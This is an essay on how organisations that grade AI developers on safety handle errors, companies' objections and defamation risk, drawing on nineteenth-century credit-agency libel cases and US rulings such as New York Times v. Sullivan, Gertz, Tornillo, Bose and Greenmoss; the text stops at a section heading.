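# Error Correction, Rights of Reply and Legal Risk for Organisations That Rate AI Developers on Safety

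## Who rates AI developers, and why errors in the ratings matter

Several organisations publish grades of how safely and openly companies develop artificial intelligence. These organisations are raters, meaning that they publish scores of somebody else, the rated party, for other people to act on. Credit bureaus, bond-rating agencies and magazines that test washing machines are also raters. Like credit bureaus, AI raters mostly grade parties that did not ask to be graded.

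Raters can give a bad mark to a company that behaved well because a researcher overlooked a document, or a good mark to a company that broke a promise because nobody outside saw the breach. The first kind of error, a false alarm, harms the company and weakens its reason for behaving well. To reduce false alarms, raters can let companies object, but companies also object to true findings, and some may threaten to sue. Older rating industries have worked on this problem since the first credit-reporting agencies of the 1840s, while AI raters have had about three years.

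### The raters

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition (2026), the Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, the criteria on which a rater scores a company. The indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Staff drew on public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and the Institute averaged them. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

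SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates frontier safety frameworks, the policy documents in which developers set out which catastrophic risks they look for and what they will do if they find them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They published all 780 scores on individual criteria, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

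Academics at Stanford and other American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models, not whether what they disclose is good. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

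AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scores the leading developers on what they do to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), but admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and to seeing the site mostly as a collection of information. Stein-Perlman said the site displayed so many numbers because they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

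The newest index, the Safety Index, rates models and does not cover company conduct. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced it in *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026. Testers send each model harmful requests and harmless requests of the same type. The score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come top. A company could lead this index despite having broken its promises about outside testing or whistleblowers. Four of the index's five evaluations are public, so someone who disputes a score can try to rerun them, which nobody can do with a panel's grade.

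### Who uses the ratings

Stelling and colleagues hope that regulators will use their work to look for gaps in what the law requires, investors to judge their exposure, businesses that build on a model to see what risks they might inherit, and campaigners to press for rules. There is some evidence that ratings are used in practice. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition of the transparency index, from October 2023, contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. When companies were asked to submit reports for the second edition, every company that had also appeared in the first published new information, and some built internal processes to do so. Ratings can therefore influence what companies do, at least in documentation and disclosure.

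Most people learn about ratings from the press. When the Summer 2026 safety index came out, Axios reported the leaders' grades and the changes in rank of Meta and xAI in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A year earlier, Semafor had reported SaferAI's scores under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gave business readers a more careful account. It recommended the index as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves and warned that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs.

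Raters also use each other's work. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, consulted SaferAI's underlying evidence, and built on AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research, though its own reviewers did all the grading. This saves work, but one overlooked document can lower a company's marks in two ratings. Readers may also take agreement between two raters as independent confirmation when both relied on the same search.

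### Three kinds of error

The simplest error is a missed or misread fact. Wan and colleagues measured how often this happens. Six of their 13 companies had not submitted reports, so the team searched the public record for them by hand while an AI agent searched it separately. Despite weeks of careful work by specialists, the team had missed relevant information that the agent found on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators per company, 13 on average. The agent also missed information on about 8 indicators per company and returned irrelevant material that only an expert could weed out. The team merged the two sets of findings before scoring, so these omissions did not reach the published reports.

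Other omissions did reach print, if critics of the 2023 edition are right. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), published by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors reviewed the scores given to BLOOM-Z, an openly released language model. The scorers had recorded that its makers did not report who owned the computers used for it, but this information was in the BLOOM-Z paper, which was linked near the top of the model's documentation. The critics were hardly neutral, since they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, but anyone can check their claim by opening the paper. An early version of their critique also failed to mention a point that the index had awarded for full access to the model, which they corrected with an apology.

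A rater can have all the facts and still apply a criterion wrongly. The 2023 index scored developers on whether they state which users and which model behaviours they permit or forbid. Commercial suppliers do this in terms of service. BLOOM-Z had a licence instead, which according to the EleutherAI critics covered the same points, but the scorers gave no credit for it. The critics counted at least seven points lost this way. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, in a year when the highest published score was 54 out of 100. To settle the dispute, somebody has to decide whether a licence satisfies a criterion drafted with terms of service in mind.

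Even trained scorers differ on such points. In the 2025 edition, two people independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and disagreed on 138 of them before discussing them. Wan and colleagues also changed a few scores late in the process because they found they had not applied a criterion consistently across companies. SaferAI's scale asks for finer distinctions, such as between a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses (25%) and one that it "moderately" addresses (50%), and Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree there.

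The remaining kind is a contestable judgement about how much weight to give each factor. SaferAI put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. These scores could differ without anyone having misread the evidence. Stelling and colleagues counted only what a company commits itself to in its framework. Meta's framework was more explicit about how a disaster might unfold and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's used phrases that left the company free to decide later. AI Lab Watch also counted research and other practices. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain and leaves the weighting to each reviewer, so two of its experts can read the same evidence and legitimately give different grades. The EleutherAI critics also complained about weighting. By their count, releasing a model's weights and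 training data, which many researchers regard as the core of transparency, was worth 3 points out of 100.

This last kind, a dispute over weights, is hardly an error, and a rater that treated every such complaint as a request for correction would never finish making corrections. It can instead publish the weights and let the company respond. To correct missed facts, the rater needs a channel through which the company can send the relevant document. To correct misapplied criteria, it needs a second reader and a rule that any new interpretation applies to every company. The rater has to keep these categories apart itself, because rated companies have little reason to do so when they object.

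The categories also matter in law. Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. An F is a judgement, but the text beside it can include factual claims that a court could check, such as the Future of Life Institute's statement that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Missed and misread facts therefore carry most of the legal danger, and disputes about weight carry the least. Findings that a company broke its own framework have become more serious since California passed SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but a rater who alleges one is now close to alleging an offence.

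Procedural fairness means that a rater tells a company what it plans to publish, gives the company a chance to answer, and explains its decision. Constitutional due process binds only governments, so private raters adopt procedural fairness by choice. They have an obvious motive, since a company that sees a draft can point out a document the rater missed before the omission does any damage. Whether the practice also makes companies behave better depends on what it allows besides corrections.

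### What errors do to the incentive to keep a promise

Suppose a developer has promised to publish the results of its safety tests before every release. Let *c* be the burden of keeping the promise, in staff time and delay, and *L* the harm from a bad rating, in lost customers, recruits or goodwill with regulators. The rater flags a breach with probability *d* if the developer breaks the promise, and with probability *a*, the false alarm rate, if the developer keeps it.

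A company that keeps its promise can expect to pay *c* + *aL*, because it bears the cost and still runs the risk of a false alarm. A company that breaks it can expect to pay *dL*. Keeping the promise is cheaper when *c* + *aL* < *dL*, that is, when

*c* < *L* × (*d* − *a*).

Suppose a bad rating costs a company 100, and the rater catches 80% of breaches but also wrongly flags 30% of the companies that kept their promises. Keeping a promise is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 100 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 50. Without false alarms, the limit would be 80.

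The table compares appeals to the rater that mostly clear innocent companies with appeals that clear innocent and guilty companies at the same rate. The last column shows the results if half of all companies break their promises.

| | Breaches flagged | False alarms | Highest cost at which keeping the promise pays | Share of flags that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 80% | 30% | 50 | 73% |
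| Appeals clear half the false alarms and a tenth of the true findings | 72% | 15% | 57 | 83% |
| Appeals clear half of both | 40% | 15% | 25 | 73% |

In the bottom row, the rater has removed as many false alarms as in the row above, but the incentive to behave has halved. The rater issues fewer flags than it did without appeals, and those flags are no more trustworthy.

By the same arithmetic, appeals that clear a share *x* of false alarms and a share *y* of true findings strengthen the incentive only if *ax* is greater than *dy*. With the numbers above, an appeal has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to clear an innocent company as a guilty one. The required ratio rises as the rater becomes more accurate, so a careful rater with a lenient appeals process can create a weaker incentive than if it heard no appeals. If false alarms were only 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 16, and the selective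 appeals in the middle row would lower the limit from 75 to 69.5.

The result comes from the economics of legal error. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled the decision to commit a crime as a comparison of expected gains and penalties, and in 1986 Ivan Png added both kinds of court error to the model. Punishing the innocent reduces the gain from obeying the law, and acquitting the guilty increases the gain from breaking it. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a rise of one percentage point in either error weakens the incentive to obey by the same amount. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why reducing such errors benefits society and how it changes the best level of enforcement and penalties. It also points out that errors discourage people from taking up useful activities. For AI developers, the useful activity could be making promises.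 A company that has published no framework cannot break one, which is a reason for raters to mark companies down for not publishing, as the Future of Life Institute does.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each student could take €10 from an anonymous partner, and the fine was also €10. In the first of two experiments, 29% stole when punishment was free of error, 81% when the guilty escaped half the time, and 87% when the innocent were fined half the time. In the second experiment, with new students who each made a single decision, 75% stole when the guilty could escape and 92% when the innocent could be fined. The researchers attributed the difference to undeserved fines leaving students with less money, which made the stolen €10 worth more to them. Once they removed this effect, the two errors increased stealing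 by about the same amount. The size of the increase was partly due to the design, because a fine equal to the amount stolen only just deters theft when enforcement is perfect, so any error can make stealing worthwhile. The students also knew the exact odds, unlike AI companies.

Henrik Lando challenged the theory itself in 2006, arguing that convicting the wrong person for a crime that did take place does not weaken deterrence. Anyone can be wrongly convicted in this way, whether or not they have committed a crime of their own, so the risk does not affect their decision to commit one. Raters rarely confuse one company with another, and their typical false alarm concerns something that did not happen, where Png's result holds. Lando's point still applies to some rating errors. If a scorer overlooks a company's licence, the company loses those points whether or not it keeps its promise to publish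 test results, so the mistake is unfair to the company but does not change its incentive to publish. Isaac Ehrlich had noted earlier that a wrongful conviction may even deter other people, provided they believe it was deserved.

That proviso is harder for a rater to meet than for a court. A fine costs the same whether or not the public trusts the judge, but a bad rating harms a company only to the extent that readers act on it. If readers learn that a quarter of the flags are wrong, they may ignore the rest. *L* would then fall, and companies would have less reason to keep any of their promises. Nobody has good figures for *L*, *d* or *a* for AI ratings, and a real index uses dozens of indicators, so the calculations above show only the direction of the effects, not their size.

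The raters know where many of their errors come from. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. Believing a false report lowers *d*, and marking down a careful company that discloses little raises *a*. Stelling and colleagues describe the same two risks in their own scores, and see no way for outsiders to tell the cases apart without independent audits. The best argument for hearing companies before publication is that they hold the missing evidence, but this is also why a rater cannot simply take their word.

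Lawsuits and subpoenas can also lower the limit. If a rater drops half of its adverse findings for fear of a suit, true and false alike, the limit falls to 25, as it does with indiscriminate appeals. If the threats come only from companies that did break their promises, the rater drops half of its true findings but keeps all of its false ones, and the limit falls to 10. A rater therefore has to decide which procedures will correct its errors without clearing companies that broke their promises, and what legal protection it needs to publish true findings.

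## 1841 to 1969: the first credit-reporting agencies and the protection of honest mistakes

The oldest legal protection for a rater that makes an honest mistake comes from the trade in credit reports. In the 1830s New York wholesalers supplied shopkeepers hundreds of miles away, who paid months later out of what they had sold. The wholesalers had little information to help them decide whom to trust. Letters of recommendation could mislead. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage (2014), in *The Untold History of Transparency*, cite a letter-writer who praised a man in writing and then sent a private warning against him. Lewis Tappan, a campaigner against slavery who worked in his brother's silk business, decided to sell better information after that firm sank into debt in the financial panic of 1837.

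### How the Mercantile Agency worked

Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841. He recruited correspondents in country towns, mostly lawyers, who wrote to him twice a year about local merchants. The Amistad Research Center's *The Mercantile Agency* (2019) reproduces some of the questions they answered, including what a man was worth, whether he had "able friends" and whether he had ever failed in business. Clerks in New York copied the answers into ledgers. Wholesalers who subscribed could ask about a customer and get a confidential reply. The agency had 133 subscribers by August 1841, according to Bunk's *Rate the Room*, and more than 150 correspondents by 1843, according to SNAC's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*, an archival catalogue entry.

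Tappan paid his correspondents no fee but gave them the work of collecting his subscribers' debts in their area, so a lawyer who reported on a merchant's solvency could earn money if the merchant stopped paying. Merchants could not check what these lawyers wrote, because the agency refused to give them copies of the entries about them. Some New York businessmen whom Tappan asked to subscribe disliked the scheme and thought it close to spying.

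### A disputed entry and a $10,000 verdict

In July 1848 the agency recorded that somebody had sued H. Beardsley & Co., a firm of merchants in Norwalk, Ohio. It added that John Beardsley's wife was about to seek a divorce and alimony, that he had transferred his property to others because of this, and that the store would probably close if she sued. Tappan's lawyers later argued that the facts about the firm were true and that the rest followed naturally from them. The Beardsleys answered that readers would wrongly infer that the business was in trouble.

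John Beardsley went to New York, traced the report to Tappan's books and complained. Tappan promised to write for details, but he relied on the same source, who confirmed the report in August and passed on further rumours. Tappan kept the entry. After the Beardsleys warned him they would sue, he transferred the business, including its ledgers, to Benjamin Douglass and another member of the Tappan family.

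Tappan's main defence was qualified privilege, which protects a false statement made in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. When the federal Circuit Court in New York tried *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan* in 1851, Judge Betts told the jury that the agency was useful and did not lose the privilege by charging for information. But Tappan could claim the privilege only for what he himself told an inquiring merchant in confidence. He had let his clerks see the ledger, and they had no interest in the Beardsleys' credit. Betts also told the jury that keeping an entry after learning it was false was evidence of malice, an improper motive that defeats the privilege. Tappan could have asked the town's officials or other men of standing instead of going back to his first informant.

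The jury awarded $10,000. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage put a mercantile agency's average profits at the time at about $40,000. The Circuit Court refused a new trial in 1867. Justice Nelson feared "an organized system of espionage and inquisition", though he saw that a ban might unduly restrict inquiries about a customer's credit. He was inclined to limit the privilege to dealings between individuals. No national agency could have worked under that limit. Tappan, for example, had employed some twenty clerks.

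In *Tappan v. Beardsley* (1870), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict for a different reason. The trial judge had let the jury hear the whole record of a divorce suit filed in Mrs Beardsley's name some months after the entry. Justice Miller wrote that anyone who read it would conclude that Tappan had conspired to bring the suit so that his report would come true. But Tappan had not been a party to the suit and could not cross-examine its witnesses. The justices ordered a new trial without deciding whether the privilege covered a credit agency. By then 22 years had passed since the entry, and a clerk had been sentenced to prison for refusing to name the Norwalk correspondent.

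### Who received the report

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had meanwhile answered the question that the Supreme Court left open. In *Ormsby v. Douglass* (1868), a subscriber who held a promissory note endorsed by a man named Ormsby had asked Douglass about him. Douglass refused to write anything down but told the subscriber, with some reluctance, what his books contained, including an accusation of a crime. The court held that the reply was privileged because the subscriber had an interest in Ormsby's credit, Douglass had a duty to answer him, and nothing in the way Douglass answered suggested bad faith. Ormsby therefore had to prove malice to win, and he could not.

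Three years later the same court ruled against Douglass's main competitor. The Bradstreet agency printed a book of ratings twice a year and corrected it with a weekly sheet, sending about 10,000 copies across the country. One of the weekly sheets contained a damaging statement about the credit of Lewis Sunderlin's firm. In *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871), the New York Court of Appeals held that the sheet was not privileged, because few if any of the recipients had an interest in Sunderlin's affairs. Bradstreet therefore had to prove the statement true or pay damages, even if the agency had honestly believed it. Printing the ratings in cipher made no difference, since every subscriber had the key.

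Judge Allen was willing to assume that such agencies were useful, and perhaps necessary to commerce, but the test was whether each recipient had a reason to know. He followed the New York Court of Appeals' *Taylor v. Church* (1853), which concerned a letter written for one firm and thirty-six others. An agency that sent every report to every subscriber could hardly show that all of them were dealing with the merchant it described, though the number of readers was not decisive in itself.

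Later courts relaxed the rule about clerks. In *Trussell v. Scarlett* (1882), the federal Circuit Court in Maryland treated a good-faith report to an interested subscriber as privileged, and did not follow Nelson's view that only an individual could claim the protection. Courts still distinguished a reply to one inquirer from a printed sheet. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage found 18 reported decisions from 1851 to 1916 in which the type of report was clear. In these, the courts recognised the privilege in nine of the 11 cases about confidential replies and in none of the seven about printed books or update sheets.

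The two courts that refused to protect confidential replies were the state supreme courts of Georgia (1886) and Idaho (1914). The Idaho judge wrote that a company that sold reports about others "must be sure that it is peddling the truth". Earlier historians, including Rowena Olegario, described American courts as increasingly friendly to the agencies by the 1870s and 1880s. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage dispute this, and their best evidence is a brief by the Mercantile Agency's lawyers from about 1907. The lawyers had an interest in finding wide protection in the American cases, but they conceded that judges had protected only confidential answers to a subscriber's request.

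The agencies adapted by printing less bad news. Until the early 1880s the Mercantile Agency's reference book graded credit as very high, high, good or fair, with nothing lower, and many businesses had no grade. When the agency had adverse news about a firm, its update sheet often carried only the words "call at office", which subscribers learned to read as a warning. In *Erber & Stickler v. R. G. Dun & Co* (1882), the federal Circuit Court in Arkansas confirmed that good-faith oral answers to interested subscribers were privileged, so the agency could safely explain the warning in person.

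### The British refusal

By 1908 the Mercantile Agency was trading as R. G. Dun & Co. and had an office in Sydney. A hardware firm there signed a form asking for information about a competitor, Macintosh, in confidence and for its own use in deciding whether to give credit. The agency sent a damaging report, Macintosh sued, and a jury awarded £800. In *Dun v. Macintosh* (1906), the High Court of Australia ruled for the agency. Macintosh then appealed to the Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for the British colonies and dominions.

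Under the rule in *Ormsby* the agency had a good case, since it had answered a specific question from a subscriber. But the Privy Council restored the verdict against it in *Macintosh v. Dun* (1908). Lord Macnaghten reasoned that the privilege exists for the general interest of society and protects people who speak from duty or in legitimate defence of their own interests, but not "persons who trade for profit in the characters of other people". The subscriber's request did not help the agency, because the agency had invited it and drafted the form. Macnaghten accepted that Dun had probably been careful, but he worried that such businesses might frighten information out of the person concerned, or buy it from dismissed servants and disloyal employees. He acknowledged that American decisions went the other way.

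Betts had considered the fee in 1851 and found it irrelevant, since merchants who jointly sent a paid agent to Ohio would have had the same protection. His view seems better, because a test based on profit protects a careless charity and leaves a careful company open to liability. Counsel for a traders' association soon argued in the House of Lords, in *London Association for Protection of Trade v Greenlands Ltd*, that *Macintosh* was wrong, or else did not apply to a body that made no profit and reported only to the member who asked.

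### What the privilege left uncorrected

Qualified privilege depended on the agency's motives and on who received the report. An honest agency did not have to show that its report was accurate, and the court in *Ormsby* never had to decide whether the accusation of crime was true. Some courts also required care. In *Douglass v. Daisley* (1902), a federal appeals court held that an agency could lose the privilege by handling information carelessly. Even then, a merchant could only claim damages and had no right to see the entry or have it changed.

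The Beardsley trial had suggested that ignoring a complaint could count as malice, which gave agencies one reason to correct their books. But a merchant had to discover an entry before he could complain about it. *Clarke has obtained Reports*, a Business History Conference paper on the agency's South Carolina ledgers, describes merchants who learned what the ledgers contained through family connections and creditors among the subscribers. Others went to the Charleston office to try to influence their reports. These methods favoured people with connections, whether or not their entries were wrong.

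Even a merchant who knew of an error could struggle to get it corrected. In 1890 the Minter brothers, shopkeepers in Sedalia, Missouri, stopped employing a local lawyer named Parmerlee, who swore to ruin them within 90 days. Parmerlee was also Bradstreet's correspondent in the town, and he began sending adverse reports. The brothers' creditors called in their loans. As Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage recount, one of the brothers went to New York and showed Bradstreet's managers complete accounts of the firm, but the rumours kept coming back. The brothers won in court in 1903 by proving Parmerlee's malice, which a merchant harmed by an honest mistake could not have done.

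Suing was also harder than the decided cases suggest. A plaintiff needed a witness who had received the report, usually a subscriber. Dun's chief lawyer, who described his general approach as to "strangle" a case before trial, proposed writing to these subscribers to remind them that the reports were confidential and that testifying would amount to admitting they had published the libel themselves. In one New Jersey case, witnesses reported that someone from the agency had threatened to take away a merchant's rating if he testified.

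The surviving letters record both the complaint and the outcome for 43 American disputes from 1880 to 1900. Dun got 14 dismissed on technicalities, the plaintiffs dropped 13, and 12 were settled for an average of $250, although the average claim against the agency was $22,400. Only four reached a court decision. The agency's files survive haphazardly, so these proportions may not be representative, but the letters show how a large rater could avoid paying even for reports that the law did not protect.

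The agency could have shown merchants their entries without losing its privilege, because defamation requires communication to a third person. But it had a practical reason not to, since a merchant with a copy of his entry had the evidence he needed for a lawsuit. The rule in *Ormsby* remained in use for more than a century, and New York courts still cited it in the 1960s and 1970s. Congress did not combine immunity for consumer credit bureaus with a duty to investigate disputed entries until 1970.

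### A poor fit for public ratings

An AI safety rater that publishes its grades on a website is in the same position as Bradstreet, but has far more readers. An investor or a business choosing a supplier may have the kind of interest that the New York judges required, but most readers of a public index are not planning to do business with the company being rated. Under *Sunderlin*, a rater that got a fact wrong could not rely on good faith, however useful the index was to the public. Lord Macnaghten's objection to profit would not apply to a nonprofit such as the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI, but the objection to indiscriminate circulation still would.

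The rater could qualify for the old privilege by sending confidential reports only to people who asked about a particular company. It would then lose most of its influence, since a company has less to fear from a bad grade that few people see. Outside researchers could not check the findings, and the company might never learn of an error. Printing only the milder grades, as the agencies did instead, would also weaken the incentive to keep safety promises.

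Private review is easier to reconcile with the old law. A rater that sends a draft only to the rated company has not yet published it to anyone else, so it can correct mistakes before taking on the risk of public circulation. For the mistakes that remain, a public rater needs a defence that does not depend on limiting the report to a small group of interested readers. In 1985, a Dun & Bradstreet credit report came before the US Supreme Court in *Greenmoss Builders*, a dispute about the constitutional protection of speech.

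## 1964 to 1990: when US courts let critics be sued or made to publish a reply

The US Supreme Court created a nationwide protection for honest mistakes in published criticism after a dispute over a newspaper advertisement. On 29 March 1960 the *New York Times* carried a full-page appeal for the civil rights movement and the legal defence of Martin Luther King Jr. The advertisement contained several errors about how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated student protesters and King. It said that police had surrounded the students' campus, when they had gone there in large numbers but not surrounded it. It also said that the dining hall had been padlocked, which was false, and that King had been arrested seven times, when he had been arrested four times. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the city's police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not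 name him.

Under Alabama law the newspaper had to prove the statements true in every detail, and the jury could presume that the statements had done damage. Sullivan did not try to prove a financial loss. About 35 of the roughly 650,000 copies of that day's paper had gone to Montgomery. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had claimed. Other officials filed four more suits over the same advertisement, and the only one that had reached trial ended in another $500,000 verdict.

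### Actual malice

In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict Sullivan had won. Justice Brennan wrote that public officials cannot recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. The malice for which credit agencies lost their qualified privilege was an improper motive, whereas actual malice concerns what the publisher believed about the truth of the statement. A rater that intensely dislikes a company can therefore publish a damaging claim about it without actual malice, provided it believes the claim.

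Alabama had allowed truth as a defence, but Brennan thought this was not enough. People who must prove every detail in court will also hold back true criticism, because they doubt they can prove it or fear the expense of trying. Under that rule, a rater would publish fewer findings against companies that did break their promises. The actual malice rule reduces that loss, but it also lets some false findings go unpunished.

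The newspaper had not checked the advertisement against articles in its own files that contradicted it. The justices did not regard this as actual malice, because the people responsible had relied on the sponsors' good reputation. Sullivan had also demanded a retraction. The newspaper replied that it was puzzled about how the words reflected on him and invited him to explain, but he sued without answering. The justices found no malice in this exchange either, partly because the letter was not a final refusal. They left open whether a refusal to retract could ever be evidence of malice.

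An AI rater that responds to a complaint by asking which sentence is wrong, and for the document that proves it, therefore faces fairly low legal risk. The risk is much higher if the company sent that document before publication and the rater printed the claim anyway, because the company can then show what the rater knew. A denial without a document carries less weight. Pre-publication review therefore reduces the number of errors but makes those that remain harder to excuse.

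### Two rulings on the same day

The Supreme Court soon extended the rule from public officials to public figures. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, was neither. He represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had shot dead. *American Opinion*, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, claimed that Gertz had helped to frame the policeman, called him a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor knew nothing about Gertz except what he had read in the article, and made no effort to check it.

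In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a private individual does not have to prove actual malice to win, even when the article concerns a public issue. States may set a lower standard, such as negligence, but they may not impose liability on a publisher who was not at fault. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury. Punitive damages and presumed damages, which are awarded without proof of loss, require proof of actual malice.

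Justice Powell gave two reasons for treating private people differently. They have fewer opportunities to answer a false statement publicly, and they have not chosen to expose themselves to the risk of one. Most public figures, he wrote in *Gertz*, have taken on a prominent role in society or pushed themselves into a particular controversy to influence its outcome. The distinction matters for AI ratings because rated parties range from household names to small firms that have never spoken publicly about safety.

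On the same day, 25 June 1974, the justices decided whether a state could make a newspaper print a reply. Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation, was running for the Florida House of Representatives when the *Miami Herald* attacked him in two editorials. The newspaper refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer, and made refusal a crime. Tornillo's was only the second recorded case under the law.

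His lawyers argued that the press had changed since the eighteenth century. Starting a newspaper had once been cheap, so people attacked in one paper could reply in another. By the 1970s most American cities had a single newspaper, often part of a chain, and its readers might never see the other side. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Burger set out this argument at length and did not deny its force, but the Court unanimously struck down the law.

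Burger's first reason was that the law penalised a newspaper for what it had printed. A reply costs money to set and print and takes space from other articles, so editors might avoid controversy. His second reason was that the state may not interfere with an editor's choice of what to publish, even if a reply costs nothing. The first reason has little force for a rater with a website, where space is almost free, but the second still applies. A state law that forced a rater to host companies' answers would therefore probably be struck down too.

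The ruling restricts only governments, so a rater can still promise every company a right of reply. Burger noted that a voluntary body, the National News Council, had been set up the year before to examine complaints about the American press. Brennan added that the decision did not settle whether a state could order a newspaper to publish a retraction of a statement proved false and defamatory.

Justice White accepted the result in Tornillo's case but was troubled by its combination with *Gertz*. People defamed by a newspaper could not make it print their side, and proving the statement false was no longer enough to clear their name, because they also had to prove fault. White thought it a "near absurdity" to give so little weight to individual dignity. His criticism applies directly to AI ratings, because a company may have no legal remedy in the United States if a careful rater overlooks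 its safety framework. The company's only way to get the record corrected is then the procedure the rater has chosen to offer.

### A loudspeaker review

*Bose v. Consumers Union*, a case against a product rater, reached the Supreme Court. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, had reviewed an unconventional Bose loudspeaker in 1970 and told readers that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander about the room. Bose sued in 1971, according to the 1981 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, not around the room. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Bose Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*, he treated Bose as a public figure but still ruled for it, finding that it had proved actual malice. He did not believe the engineer responsible, who had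 testified that "about the room" meant along the wall.

The appeals court reversed. According to a 1983 column by the media lawyer James Goodale, the judges agreed that the wording was imprecise but reasoned that if this kind of imprecision were enough, actual malice would "require little more than proof of falsity". In 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* It also held that appeal judges in such cases must examine the whole record themselves rather than simply defer to a trial judge's finding of actual malice. A rater wrongly found to have acted with actual malice can therefore have that finding reviewed afresh on appeal.

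Consumers Union won even though the trial judge had found its review wrong, but winning took 13 years. The two sides might have settled the factual dispute much sooner. Bose's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Consumers Union had refused the company founder's request to demonstrate the effect. According to the lawyer, the engineer then promised to name the recordings used in the test but never did, so Bose could not play them to dealers to show that the instruments stayed in place. This is one side's account, but it illustrates why a tester should publish enough detail for the company to repeat the test, as Artificial Analysis does for most of its Safety Index.

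### A false report to five subscribers

On 26 July 1976 the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet wrongly told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. The agency was paying a 17-year-old high school student to read bankruptcy filings, and the student had attributed a former Greenmoss employee's petition to the company. The agency routinely checked such reports with the businesses concerned, but it did not check this one.

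Greenmoss's president heard about the report from his bank the same day. He telephoned the agency, explained the mistake and asked who had received the report so that he could reassure them, but the agency refused to tell him. About a week later, it sent the five subscribers a correction, telling them that a former employee had filed for bankruptcy and that Greenmoss "continued in business as usual". The president found this inadequate and asked again for the names, and the agency again refused. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

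In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court let the award stand, though no opinion had a majority. The Vermont Supreme Court had reasoned that a credit agency did not deserve the same protection as the news media. The justices who upheld the award relied instead on the report's subject, holding that the limits on damages in *Gertz* do not apply when a statement concerns no public issue. A private plaintiff can then receive presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. Powell noted that the report went to only five subscribers, who had agreed not to pass it on. He also thought that the profit motive made such reports hard to deter and that agencies already had a market incentive to be accurate.

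In the New York case of *Sunderlin*, Bradstreet had lost its privilege because its report circulated widely, but in 1985 a small, confidential circulation counted against the agency. The two rules can coexist because the first comes from the common law and the second from the Constitution. A wide readership now helps a public AI rater show that it is taking part in a public debate.

### Who proves falsity, and what counts as opinion

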